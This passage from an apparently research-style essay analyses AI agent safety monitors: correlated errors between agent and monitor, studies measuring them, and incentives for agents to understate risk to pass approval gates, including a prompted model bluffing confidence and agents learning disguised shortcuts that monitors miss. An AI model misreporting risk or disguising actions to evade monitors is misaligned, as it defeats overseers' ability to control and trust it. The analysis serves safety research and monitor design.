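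Their AUROCs of 0.51 to 0.58 after the work are also far below the 0.99 that Khullar and colleagues measured in a fresh context. The tasks probably explain most of the difference, since SWE-bench Pro requires larger changes than the older benchmark Khullar and colleagues used. A fresh context lets a model use the judgment it has, but on hard tasks that judgment may be close to chance.

A new run of the same model also can't supply facts that are missing from the record. It would have caught the mistake with the 614 junctions only if it had checked where the links led, which the first run could have done too.

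## Correlated errors between the agent and its estimator

A model from another company might also have missed the 614 junctions. If an agent proposes only actions it rates as safe, the only harmful actions that reach the monitor are ones the agent has misjudged, and these may be the hardest to recognize. The monitor's miss rate can therefore be much higher in use than on harmful actions in general. The operator needs to know the monitor's miss rate on harmful actions that the agent rated as safe.

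### The joint-miss formula

Take only the harmful actions. Let a be the share that the agent wrongly judges safe and m the monitor's miss rate. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on a × m of these actions. In general,

P(both wrong) = am + ρ√(a(1 − a)m(1 − m))

Here ρ is the correlation between the two sets of errors. It is 0 if they are independent and positive if the agent and the monitor tend to miss the same actions. Dividing the result by a gives the share of the agent's misjudged actions that the monitor also misses. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) uses the same identity for pairs of safeguards.

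With a = 0.2, m = 0.1 and ρ = 0.5:

0.02 + 0.5 × √(0.2 × 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.02 + 0.06 = 0.08

Out of 1,000 harmful actions, the agent misjudges 200, and the monitor misses 80 of those, or 40%. The monitor misses only 20 of the 800 actions that the agent recognizes as harmful, which brings its overall miss rate down to 10%, but the agent would rarely propose those 800 actions.

| ρ | Actions both miss, per 1,000 | Share of the agent's misjudged actions that the monitor misses |
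|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 10% |
| 0.2 | 44 | 22% |
| 0.5 | 80 | 40% |
| 0.67 | 100 | 50% |

The table stops at 0.67 because this monitor misses only 100 actions in total. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that ρ can reach 1 only when the two error rates are equal, so values from pairs with different error rates are hard to compare. They also stress that a second check can still help when ρ is positive. With ρ at 0.5, the monitor stops 120 of the 200 misjudged actions, compared with 180 for an independent monitor.

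*Harnessing Disagreement* (2026) measured all the terms of the formula for two agents in an automated triage system. Over 82,332 cases, one agent was wrong 19.3% of the time and the other 19.7%. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong in 3.8% of cases. Both were wrong in 13.4%, which gives a ρ of 0.61. When the first agent was wrong, the second was also wrong 69% of the time.

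### Where shared errors come from

An estimator with the same weights as the agent has the same knowledge gaps. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, had 28 models approve or reject claims, mathematical solutions and programs. Repeated samples from one model made nearly the same errors, and a vote among three samples was hardly better than one.

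Models with different weights may still share training data. If most guides on the public internet describe a command as harmless cleanup, models from several companies may all classify it as harmless.

Shared inputs can mislead even two models that have nothing else in common. If an outdated internal page lists a live server as retired, an agent and a monitor that rely on the page will both approve deleting the server. Text planted by an attacker can mislead them in the same way. Zanolini (2026), in *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors*, found that when payment monitors wrongly approved a fraud, the errors correlated with the record they had read rather than with their model family.

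Finally, both models may have the facts right but share an incomplete idea of harm. According to *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* (2026), guard models (models trained or prompted to flag unsafe behavior) mainly look for forbidden actions. Such a guard could pass an agent that closes a customer's account but never sends the required notice. Guards also tend to be weak on particular kinds of harm. In one part of *Poly-Guard* (2025) based on social-media rules, guards averaged an F1 score of 0.715 for hate speech but 0.273 for identity misrepresentation. With an average that low, replacing one guard with another probably wouldn't help much.

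Each kind of separation between agent and estimator removes different causes:

| Estimator | Shared weights | Shared training data | Shared inputs | Shared idea of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, fresh context | Remain | Remains | Removes only the old conversation | Remains |
| Different model, same company | Removed | Mostly remains | Remain | Mostly remains |
| Different company | Removed | Partly removed | Remain | Partly removed |
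| Critic trained only on recorded failures | Removed | Removed | Remain | Replaced by whatever the record counts as failure |
| Same model, different evidence | Remain | Remains | Removed | Remains |

No row in the table removes every cause of correlated errors. Choosing a monitor from another company, the most obvious precaution, doesn't help when both models read the same outdated page. Some errors also coincide because a case is hard, and Alotaibi and Ahmed found that difficulty explained much of the association between the safeguards they tested. More information might help with a hard case even if changing the model doesn't.

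### Evidence from question answering

Most measurements of shared error come from questions with known answers. Kim and colleagues found that when two models on one public leaderboard were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guesses among the wrong options. On a second leaderboard with more options per question, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

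The 60% measures how often the two models' answers match when both are wrong. It doesn't measure how often both are wrong, so it is not a value of ρ. If the only possible answers are "safe" and "harmful", two wrong answers always match.

The same study suggests that choosing an estimator from a different company gives limited protection against correlated errors. On the first leaderboard, sharing a company raised the agreement rate by about 2 percentage points. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13.5 points more often. A model from Google and one from the company Writer, which have no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

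Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of similarity called CAPA, for chance adjusted probabilistic agreement:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that two models give the same answer when each draws its answer from the probabilities it assigns to the options. Chance agreement is the agreement expected from two independent models with the same accuracies as the pair being compared, if they spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. A CAPA of 0 means the models agree no more than such an independent pair would, and higher values mean more similar mistakes.

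In the earlier example, the agent is right on 80% of harmful actions and the monitor on 90%. If their errors were independent, their chance agreement would be 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. Both are wrong on 8% and both are right on 78%, so their observed agreement is 0.86. Most of that agreement comes from both models being fairly accurate, so CAPA subtracts the chance agreement. If each model answers only "safe" or "harmful", CAPA is (0.86 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74), or about 0.46.

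Goel and colleagues had nine models mark the written answers of 39 others without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy (partial correlations of 0.35 to 0.65). Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from a much smaller model in its own family as correct, compared with 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the small model had scored lower on multiple-choice versions of the questions (41% compared with 51%).

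Kim and colleagues found a similar bias and traced it to shared errors, where a judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have given the same answer. A monitor could approve a harmful command for the same reason.

Goel and colleagues also found that, across 130 models, CAPA between models from different developers rose with accuracy, and that harder questions explained little of the rise. A more capable monitor will make fewer mistakes, but those it makes may be more likely to match a capable agent's. The researchers caution that these are correlations, and that they measured similarity only on multiple-choice questions.

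Two studies from 2026 give numbers that fit the formula. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how one sentence relates to another, for example whether it follows from or contradicts it. The average ρ between two models' errors was 0.39. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. In a vote, k judges with an average correlation ρ are worth about

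k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent judges. For these nine, that is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2. Kohli found that difficulty, measured by how much 100 people disagreed about each item, explained only 7% to 14% of the panel's shortfall on this dataset. That is far less than Alotaibi and Ahmed's result would suggest, but what people find hard may differ from what models find hard.

Li and Hai report an average correlation of about 0.6 between open models from different families. This correlation is on an assumed underlying scale, and at error rates of 20% and 10% it corresponds to a ρ of roughly 0.33. After adjusting for capability and type of task, they found no clear sign that models from the same family shared more errors on bad cases. If these values held for the monitor in the example, it would miss 30% to 33% of the agent's misjudged actions.

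Forecasting is closer to risk estimation, because the models state probabilities of future events. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) found an average error correlation of 0.77 among GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 questions. This figure overstates how much the models share misconceptions, because Spiro defines error as the forecast minus the outcome, and both models in a pair face the same outcome. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have almost perfectly correlated errors, even with no misconception in common.

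*Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) instead tested which models improve a combined forecast. On 113 questions, removing Grok 4 from the best team lowered the team's score by 1.7 points, on a scale where a constant forecast of 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Removing GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered it by less than 0.1. Grok 4 ranked only third in accuracy, but its forecasts differed more from the rest. The second most valuable member was an open model fine-tuned for forecasting, so additional training may be another way to make an estimator's errors differ from the agent's. The sample was small, and the paper gives no confidence intervals.

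All of this is indirect evidence about risk, because a benchmark question contains the information needed to answer it, while the danger of a command may depend on a link or a backup setting that neither the agent nor the estimator has looked at. Their errors could be more correlated than in question answering if they share inputs, or less correlated if the estimator has its own evidence.

### Evidence from agents

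*OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026), the most direct test on agents, added hidden traps to the environments of ordinary computer tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could already complete. For example, the user asks the agent to clear the YouTube history, but the browser also holds other history that the agent should keep. The agent finished 17 of 45 such tasks unsafely without a monitor, and 15 with Gemini 3 Pro as the monitor. The monitor made one unsafe run safe and halted another, but it also halted a run that had been safe without it.

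About 15 of the agent's 17 unsafe runs (88%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 66% to 97%) got past Gemini 3 Pro, a monitor from another company. The monitor correctly classified 84% of single actions in a set written mostly to be unsafe, but 50% of actions taken from the agent's own runs in the trapped environments. Gemini 3 Pro had also written the actions in the first set, which may have made them easier for it to recognize.

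On the actions from the agent's own runs, GPT-5.1 scored 57% and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the agent's own model, scored 43%. This order would be expected if sharing weights with the agent made an estimator worse, but with only 58 actions the difference could be chance. The traps may also have been hard for every model. An operator would lose the same files whether the errors came from shared weights or hard traps, but the remedy would differ.

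Other tests show that a guard's performance on one set of cases is a poor predictor of its performance on another. In *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), the guard model Llama Guard 3 missed 15% of violations in a curated set but 46% of prompt injections in an agent benchmark, at nearly the same false-alarm rate. *BraveGuard* (2026) tested guards on records of an agent running on GPT-5.5. Ready-made guards classified 39% of the records correctly, worse than a coin flip, while guards trained on records of agents at work reached 82%. These studies don't separate errors the guard shares with the agent from errors caused by unfamiliar cases, but both make standard benchmark results too optimistic.

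### When judging is easier than acting

A monitor that shares the agent's blind spots can still help if judging an action is easier than choosing one. The earlier results on same-model verifiers suggest that judging is often easier, and newer experiments measure the difference more closely.

For *SameFact*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote 300 pairs of situations that differ in a single fact, such as whether a policy permits an upload. In all six models, this fact changed the model's verdict on the action more than it changed the model's own next step. The extreme case was GLM-4.7-Flash, which took the unsafe action 98% of the time but blocked it 59% of the time when asked to judge. It blocked the safe version less than 1% of the time. Even this model, used as its own monitor, would have stopped more than half of its unsafe actions.

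*SEAM* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring how many of an agent's harmful actions its estimator misses. In its tasks, the agent can recognize the harm only by combining facts from different screens. For example, a colleague asks the agent to book a spa session for Mei. One page gives the hot tub's temperature as 40 °C, and another records that Mei is pregnant and should avoid water above 38 °C.

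The researchers later showed the same models the relevant pages together and asked whether to proceed or stop. Models that reasoned before answering failed to say "stop" in 3% to 10% of all harmful cases, but in 11% to 19% of the cases where they had carried out the harm themselves as agents. A positive correlation would predict this higher miss rate on their own bad actions, though they still caught more than four in five. They also said "stop" in 9% to 15% of the harmless versions, which is a high false-alarm rate for everyday work.

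The correlation was probably modest because in many of these failures the agent knew about the risk but didn't act on it. In at least half of the harmful runs by the reasoning models that Zhou and colleagues examined, the agent had written down the conflict before it confirmed the booking. A second look can catch that kind of error, but it will help less if the agent doesn't know that hot water is a risk in pregnancy.

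The results also depended on how the researchers asked. When they interrupted one agent just before the final click and asked whether to proceed, harmful bookings fell by only 5 points without reasoning and 12 points with it. When the decisive fact came from an email several screens earlier, the agent answered "stop" in only 2% to 14% of harmful cases. A separate judgment with all the relevant pages in view helped more. Proprietary models, including Claude Opus 5.5, carried out at most 3.6% of the harms, which left few harms for a monitor to prevent. However, three of the five configurations finished fewer than two thirds of the harmless tasks.

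*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) studied 37 models solving problems and checking solutions, and found that the gain from checking was smallest when a model checked itself and largest when the checker came from another model family. The gain is the share of accepted answers that are right minus the solver's own accuracy. If a solver is right 60% of the time and 75% of the answers its checker accepts are right, the gain is 15 points. More accurate models were also more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or other models in their family.

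The gains were highest in mathematics and logic, where a checker can work through the steps. Checking whether an agent's path lies outside the project folder is a similar task. The advantage of judging over acting may be smaller for questions that can't be checked this way, such as whether anybody still needs a file.

### What to show the estimator

Auto mode withholds the agent's explanations from its classifier because they could mislead it. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) provides evidence for that choice. It changed the written reasoning in records of agents' work, left the actions and results as they were, and found that judges became much more likely to accept failed work. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) warns that biased or rationalizing reasoning can mislead a monitor even when the agent doesn't intend it to.

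But withholding context also removes facts. When Zhou and colleagues showed a model only the page about Mei or only the page about the hot tub, its answers didn't distinguish harmful bookings from harmless ones. With all the pages, it answered "stop" about 90 percentage points more often for the harmful ones. But more context doesn't always improve detection. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) found that giving a robot's guard a camera image as well as text reduced false alarms but also diluted the signs of danger.

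The formula shows when withholding context from the monitor helps. Suppose the agent still misjudges 20% of harmful actions, and hiding part of the context doubles the monitor's overall miss rate from 10% to 20% but lowers ρ from 0.5 to 0.1. The monitor then misses 28% of the harmful actions that the agent misjudges, down from 40%. If ρ fell only to 0.3, that share would rise to 44%. In this example, withholding helps only if ρ falls below 0.25.

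An operator can often avoid the choice by separating the agent's claims from the evidence. For example, a monitor can look up a server's recent traffic instead of relying on the agent's statement that the server is retired. This removes a shared source of error and adds information, but it requires an extra query and works only where an independent record exists.

### Testing on the agent's own mistakes

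A developer can't get ρ from a leaderboard but can choose a monitor without it, by directly measuring the share of the agent's misjudged actions that the monitor also misses. The developer runs the agent without the monitor in a realistic test environment and finds the harmful actions by checking what happened to files, permissions and settings. The monitor then judges those actions with the information it would have in real use. It also judges harmless actions from the same runs, which gives the false-alarm rate.

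To test a monitor, a company needs a way to find harmful actions that doesn't depend on the monitor. If the company learns about harmful actions only when the monitor blocks them, the test will leave out those that both the agent and the monitor missed, and the monitor will seem to catch everything. Anthropic's set of 52 real overeager actions partly meets this requirement because people found them.

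Such tests need many real mistakes. If a monitor catches all of 30 harmful actions, the developer can conclude with 95% confidence only that it misses fewer than about 10% of such actions. Planted examples are easier to obtain and can reveal an obviously weak monitor, but *OSGuard* shows how much they can overstate a monitor's performance. The developer also has to repeat the test after replacing either model, because a new agent may make mistakes that the old monitor can't recognize.

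## The incentive to understate risk

All the errors described so far could occur even if the agent reports its best estimate. But when the report determines whether the agent may act, the agent can gain by reporting a lower risk than it expects. The theory of this problem is older than language models and comes from work on how to pay human forecasters.

### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule gives a forecaster a score based on her forecast and what then happens. The rule is proper if reporting her real belief maximizes her expected score, and strictly proper if every other report lowers it.

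Suppose an agent believes that an action is safe with probability p, and reports r. Its risk estimate is 1 − r, so overstating safety means understating risk. Let Y be 1 if the action turns out to be safe and 0 if it causes harm. The Brier score charges a penalty of (r − Y)², which is (1 − r)² after a safe action and r² after a harmful one. On average the agent pays

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = (r − p)² + p(1 − p)

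The last term doesn't depend on the report, and (r − p)² is zero for an honest report and positive for any other. The agent therefore minimizes its expected penalty by reporting honestly, and a misreport raises that penalty by (r − p)². If the agent believes an action is 91% likely to be safe, its expected penalty is 0.0819 for reporting 91% and 0.0835 for reporting 95%, which is 0.0016 more.

Some natural-looking penalties don't have this property. If the penalty were the absolute difference between r and Y, an honest report of 91% would receive an average penalty of 0.1638, but a report of 100% would receive only 0.09. An agent trained on that penalty would learn to claim certainty.

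The logarithmic score is also strictly proper. Its penalty is −ln(q), where q is the probability the agent gave to what actually happened. This score penalizes understated rare risks much more than the Brier score does. In the earlier example, the agent reported a true risk of 0.005 as 0.0005. Under the Brier score, this tenfold understatement adds about 1/12,000 as much to the expected penalty as reporting a risk of 50% would. Under the logarithmic score, it adds about 1/94 as much. Training an agent with the Brier score therefore gives it very little reason to get small risks right, even when the score is its only incentive.

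### When the report triggers a decision

These proofs assume that the forecaster cares only about his score. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) drops that assumption. In its example, a mayor plans to hold a ceremony in the park but will rent a banquet hall if the forecast probability of rain is above some threshold. The forecaster is related to the hall's owner and gets a small kickback if the mayor rents it. If he thinks the probability is a little below the threshold, he can report one just above it and collect the kickback, with only a small loss of accuracy.

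Boutilier's remedy is a compensation rule, a payment that, added to the forecaster's private benefit, gives a proper score. The mayor could pay an ordinary proper score and deduct the value of the kickback whenever she rents the hall, so the forecaster would have no reason to prefer the hall. But she has to know what the kickback is worth. If she knows only roughly, she can't guarantee honesty, though she can limit the exaggeration by making the score more sensitive near the threshold, where a small lie changes the decision.

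Even a forecaster with no private stake can have an incentive to misreport when its forecasts guide a decision, because only the chosen option has an outcome to score. In 2010, Othman and Sandholm studied a decision maker who asks how likely each option is to succeed and then picks the best one. They proved that none of the common scoring rules gives the forecaster the right incentives, although they constructed a special one that does. *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (Frongillo and Kash, 2012) counts such decisions among the settings that don't fit the standard theory.

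For example, suppose one plan has a 50% chance of success and another has 10%. The forecaster earns 1 − (r − Y)², where r is the reported chance that the chosen plan succeeds, and Y is 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. If he reports both chances honestly, the decision maker picks the first plan and the forecaster earns 0.75 on average. If he instead reports 5% for the first plan and 10% for the second, the decision maker picks the second and the forecaster earns 0.91 on average, because the outcome of a plan with a 10% chance of success is easier to predict than that of a plan with a 50% chance.

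A gate has the same problem, because nobody finds out whether a blocked deletion would have destroyed anything. If the developer scores only the actions that run, adding a constant to the score can change the agent's incentives, though it would normally make no difference. With a penalty of (r − Y)², an agent that honestly reports a 5% risk receives an average penalty of 0.0475 if the action runs and none if it is blocked, so it may overstate the risk to avoid being scored. With a reward of 1 − (r − Y)², the same agent receives 0.9525 on average if the action runs and nothing if it is blocked, so it may understate the risk.

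Yiling Chen, Ian Kash and colleagues worked out which decision rules avoid this. The rule has to give every option some chance of being chosen. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) explains that forecasters only need to trust that the rule does so. A gate could run one blocked action in a hundred at random and multiply its score by 100 to make up for the 99 it never scores. But out of 1,000 deletions blocked as too dangerous, about ten would then go ahead. For irreversible actions, a developer would have to get the missing outcomes from a sandbox instead. Random approval also fixes only the scoring, so the agent would still have an interest in being approved.

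### A gate that allows for exaggeration

In *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, Lovén and Tarkoma (2026) ask what a designer should do about that interest if she can't pay compensation and controls only the gate. In their model, the agent knows the true probability p that its action is safe. It incurs an accuracy penalty on every report and gets a fixed benefit from approval, however the action turns out.

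Suppose the user wants to run only actions that are at least 95% safe. The accuracy penalty is (p − r)², and approval is worth 0.0016 in the same units.

If the gate approves any report of 95% or more, an agent with a less safe action will exaggerate whenever the lie costs less than approval is worth:

(0.95 − p)² < 0.0016, or p > 0.91

The gate therefore runs actions with a risk of up to 9%, nearly twice what the user wanted.

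Now suppose the gate approves only reports of 99% or more. An agent will exaggerate up to 99% if (0.99 − p)² is less than 0.0016, so it will exaggerate for actions with p above 0.95, which are exactly the actions the user wants to run.

| True safety | Report with a gate at 95% | Decision | Report with a gate at 99% | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | Blocks | 90% | Blocks |
| 93% | 95% | Runs | 93% | Blocks |
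| 96% | 96% | Runs | 99% | Runs |
| 99.5% | 99.5% | Runs | 99.5% | Runs |

In general, with this penalty,

gate = required safety + √(value of approval / weight on accuracy)

The report is false for every action between 95% and 99% safe, but the exaggeration is predictable, so the gate at 99% still makes the right decision every time.

Lovén and Tarkoma prove that the designer can't avoid the exaggeration by choosing a cleverer gate. Suppose the gate ran each action with a probability equal to its stated safety. Every agent not already close to 100% would then exaggerate by the same 0.0008, which the designer could subtract. But this gate would have a 50% chance of running an action that is only 50% safe. To run everything above 95% and nothing below it, the gate has to make the probability of approval jump or climb steeply at some point, and agents just short of that point will exaggerate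 to reach it.

The gate can raise the chance of approval gradually instead of using a single cut-off. In the example, the chance could rise in a straight line from 0 at a stated safety of 97% to 1 at 99%, and the gate would still separate the actions perfectly. This slope, 50 percentage points of approval for each point of stated safety, is the gentlest that works with this penalty. A slightly gentler slope does little damage because the loss grows with the cube of the shortfall.

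### Where the correction fails

Because a report can't go above 100%, the most an agent can lose by overstating the safety of an action that is exactly 95% safe is (1 − 0.95)² = 0.0025. If approval is worth more than that, agents with actions below the standard will claim certainty, and no cut-off will keep them out. With approval worth 0.01, even a gate that required a reported safety of 100% would let through every action that is more than 90% safe.

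The limit shrinks quickly as the safety standard rises. The last column assumes that the agent gets a reward of 1 for approval, the usual reward for finishing a task.

| Required safety | Most that approval can be worth | Weight on accuracy needed if approval earns 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.0025 | 400 |
| 99% | 0.0001 | 10,000 |
| 99.9% | 0.000001 | 1,000,000 |

The risk threshold for clearing out the folder in the first section was 0.001, the last row of the table. At that threshold, the correction would require a million times as much reward for accuracy as for finishing the work. A developer could hardly train an agent that way, so the correction fails when the user most needs it.

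The gate can discourage false reports by approving only some of the actions that qualify. When approval is worth 0.01 to the agent and the standard is 95%, the gate can require a report of 100% and then run a random quarter of the actions that meet it. The chance of approval is then worth 0.0025, so only agents whose honest estimate is above 95% gain by exaggerating it to 100%. But the user loses three quarters of the good actions. With a standard of 99.9% and approval worth 0.0016, the gate could run only about one in 1,600 of the qualifying actions.

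The logarithmic score has no such limit. An agent that reports 100% safety and then causes harm receives an infinite penalty. So however much approval is worth, there is a report below 100% that only agents with safe enough actions will make. If actions must be at least 95% likely to be safe and approval is worth 0.1 on the logarithmic scale, the gate should require a report of about 99.73%.

In practice, this advantage also has a limit. If approval is worth 1, the gate must be set at a stated risk of about 4 in 100 billion, and no language model can distinguish a risk that small from one ten times as large. Developers also tend to cap the reports, because an infinite penalty would ruin a training run. If they count every report above 99.9% as 99.9%, overstating the safety of a 95% safe action lowers the model's expected score by at most about 0.148, and the correction fails once approval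 is worth more than that.

### What the designer has to know

The designer needs three things to place the gate:

- the required level of safety, which follows from the benefit and the harm;
- how much approval is worth to the agent compared with accuracy;
- the exact form of the accuracy score.

She doesn't need to know how common dangerous actions are, because the gate depends only on the agent whose action barely meets the standard. This is an advantage over the monitors in the earlier sections, whose thresholds an operator has to recalibrate when the mix of cases changes.

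The second item, the value of approval, is the hardest to find out. If the designer assumes that approval is worth 0.0016 and it's really worth 0.0036, her gate at 99% will let through every action above 93%. If it's worth 0.0004, the gate will block good actions between 95% and 97%. The right gate also depends on the exact score used. In one of Lovén and Tarkoma's examples, the Brier formula puts the gate at 0.70, but the correct gate for the score in use is 0.62.

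The number of outcomes needed to measure the exaggeration grows with 1/(exaggeration)². It takes roughly 600 outcomes to detect an exaggeration of four percentage points, and a million to detect one of a tenth of a point. A quicker sign is a cluster of reports exactly at the cut-off, which honest reports would not normally produce, though an agent that answers in whole percentages will produce some clustering anyway.

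The correction also makes the number unreliable for other uses. In the example, a reported 99% chance that the action is safe could mean a true chance anywhere from 95% to 99%. That doesn't matter if only that gate uses the number. But some other gates multiply the risk by the severity of the harm, and an auditor may want to know how much risk an agent took over a month. Both would use a risk of 1% when the true risk could be 5%.

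The model is also generous in assuming that the agent knows the true probability, works out its best report exactly, makes one decision and reports one number. The coding agents that Kaddour and colleagues tested overestimated their chances of success by 30 points or more, even though they had nothing to gain from it. Raising the gate by four points to absorb strategic exaggeration would do almost nothing about an unintentional error of that size.

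### Rewarding calibration in training

Reinforcement learning affects a language model's forecasts much as payment affects a person's, because it makes rewarded behavior more likely. No published experiment appears to have trained an agent whose own estimates of the risk of harm determine whether it may act, and then measured how training changed those estimates. The available experiments concern other kinds of report.

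Several groups have put a proper scoring rule into the reward for answering questions, as Hathidara did for an agent's predictions of success. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, started from the observation that a model which earns a point for a right answer and nothing for admitting ignorance will learn to guess. They had the model state its confidence and imagined a user who accepts the answer only if that confidence is at least t. The reward is 1 for an accepted right answer, −1 for an accepted wrong answer and 2t − 1 for a withheld answer. Averaged over all values of t from 0 to 1, this becomes

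reward = Y − (r − Y)²

where r is the stated confidence and Y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it's wrong. This is a point for being right minus the Brier penalty.

The model does best by stating its real confidence, even though the stated confidence decides whether the user sees the answer. If the user's threshold is t, the model's reward for a withheld answer is 2t − 1. An accepted answer with probability t of being right has the same average reward, t − (1 − t) = 2t − 1. The model therefore gains from acceptance only when its real confidence is above the threshold. In the earlier example with the gate at 99%, by contrast, approval is worth 0.0016 to the agent even when the action does harm.

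A developer could apply the same idea to actions by rewarding the agent with the action's value to the user, which is B if the action is safe, B − H if it does harm, and zero if the gate blocks it. The agent would then gain from approval, on average, only when the risk is below B/H, so it would have no reason to get a riskier action through the gate. But the developer would need a reliable record of harm, as they would for a safety critic. If the record misses half the harmful actions, the agent's risk threshold will be twice the user's.

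After training on mathematics problems, the small model Qwen3-4B improved its ratio of right to wrong answers when it could withhold answers in which it had low confidence. On a hard set of competition problems, the improvement was 0.806 on a logarithmic scale, compared with 0.207 for GPT-5. On factual questions, which its training did not cover, Qwen3-4B was about as well calibrated as Grok-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, although it answered far fewer correctly. So training can teach a model to report its confidence honestly, and the skill carries over to at least one other kind of question.

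The design of the reward mattered. In an earlier version, the model was given the threshold t and left to decide whether to answer. Honesty is also optimal in theory under that reward, but the trained model barely responded to t and withheld too many answers even when mistakes carried no penalty. Training may not find a reward's optimum, even when that optimum is the desired behavior.

They also tested the critic already included in their training method, a network that writes no text and only predicts how much reward an answer will receive. Its prediction was a strong baseline for estimating the probability that the answer was right. Like a safety critic, it is not rewarded when an answer is accepted.

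All these results concern whether an answer is correct, and they come from training in which the model had nothing to gain from overconfidence. If a developer then trained the model as an agent, with a reward of 1 for each finished task and 0 for a blocked one, approval would be worth about 400 times the limit for a 95% standard, even if the developer kept a calibration reward of weight 1.

### Rewarding the report separately

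Another approach is to separate the report's reward from every other reward. OpenAI's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025) trained a version of GPT-5 to write a second report after its answer, stating whether it had followed its instructions and where it had fallen short. The confession's reward depends only on its honesty and doesn't affect the answer's reward, so a model that cheated on a task loses no reward by admitting it. The model often confessed when it had misbehaved in its answer, and training made its confessions modestly more honest.

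Lovén and Tarkoma's analysis supports this design. If the agent's other rewards are the same whatever it reports, a strictly proper score makes honesty optimal. But keeping those rewards the same means the approval gate must ignore the report, which, as they point out, makes the gate useless. A confession avoids this problem because it comes after the work, when there is nothing left to approve, whereas a risk estimate has to come before it.

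During training, a developer could still ask the model for risk estimates, score them against outcomes in a sandbox and never let them affect which actions run. The gate would use the estimates only after training had ended. The model would then have learned to report risk in a setting where honest estimates scored best. It is unclear whether it would keep reporting honestly once it could tell that approval depended on its estimates. The confession results don't settle this, because they concern past conduct rather than future harm. The honesty reward for confessions also depends on a judge that can recognize a false one.

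### A model told to win approval

*The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) uses a repeated exchange between an agent and a user to test what a model does when it can tell whether it is likely to succeed. For each task, the agent reports high or low confidence, and the user either pays it a fee to do the task or does the work herself. The agent collects the fee even if it fails. The user sees the result only if she delegates, and she trusts the agent less after a failure.

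The researchers prove that honest reporting can't be an equilibrium in their two-round version, even though the agent has a reputation to protect. If the user believed the agent was honest, she would blame a failure on bad luck. The agent would then lose nothing by bluffing, so it would bluff. How often it bluffs depends on how much it values the current fee compared with the next one, and on whether its reputation would survive a failure.

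They then put a language model in the agent's place and told it the true probability of success for each task, so that any false report had to come from the incentive. The model reported high confidence on 98% of the tasks it would probably complete and on 56% of those it would probably fail. It bluffed on at least half of the hard tasks in 75 of the 100 situations tested.

The model bluffed 72% of the time in situations where the only equilibrium is to bluff every time. The shortfall seems to come from misjudging the user rather than from honesty. When asked to estimate its earnings from each report, the model chose the report with the higher estimate 95% of the time. But it put the chance that the user would accept a high report at 68%, when she was certain to accept, and it underestimated how well its reputation would survive. A model that predicted the user's behavior more accurately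 would presumably bluff more.

In a second test, the model answered real multiple-choice mathematics questions and had to judge its own chances of being right. Outside the game, its average confidence was 82% and its accuracy was 73%. Inside the game, the gap between confidence and accuracy grew from about 10 points to 19. The model was still more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones, but the average difference fell from 29 points to 14. Among answers with a stated confidence of 90% or more, 87% were right outside the game and 74% inside it.

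The bluffs here were mixed in with honest high reports, so no cut-off can separate them. That makes them harder to correct than a uniform exaggeration, or than the less uniform one that Lovén and Tarkoma's gate corrects by moving the cut-off. Arghal and colleagues calculate that the bluffing in the first test removed 68% of what the user could have gained from delegating. About 71% of that loss would remain even if she knew exactly how often the agent bluffed, because the reports no longer contain the information she needs.

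These tests created the incentive through the prompt, so they are weaker evidence about training than a training experiment would be. The models also reported their probability of success, not of harm. A model might bluff less about harm than about a mathematics question, since its safety training presumably covers harm more. Still, the result shows that a model that knows the true probability will not always state it when asked.

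### Training against a monitor

An external estimator can avoid this problem because it isn't rewarded when an action runs. A safety critic gets no reward for finished tasks, and a prompted monitor gets no reward at all while it's working.

This independence depends on how developers train the monitor. Claude Code's users approve more than 90% of permission requests, so a monitor trained to agree with them would match their decisions more than 90% of the time if it approved everything. A developer under pressure to interrupt users less often could also unintentionally bias a monitor toward approval by penalizing false alarms more heavily than misses.

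Even a monitor with no stake can lose its value if the agent trains against its verdicts. Suppose a harmful shortcut earns an agent 1, and the developer subtracts 2 whenever the monitor flags it. The monitor catches 90% of open shortcuts but only 20% of disguised ones. The average rewards are then:

- open shortcut: 1 − 0.9 × 2 = −0.8
- disguised shortcut: 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.6
- no shortcut: 0

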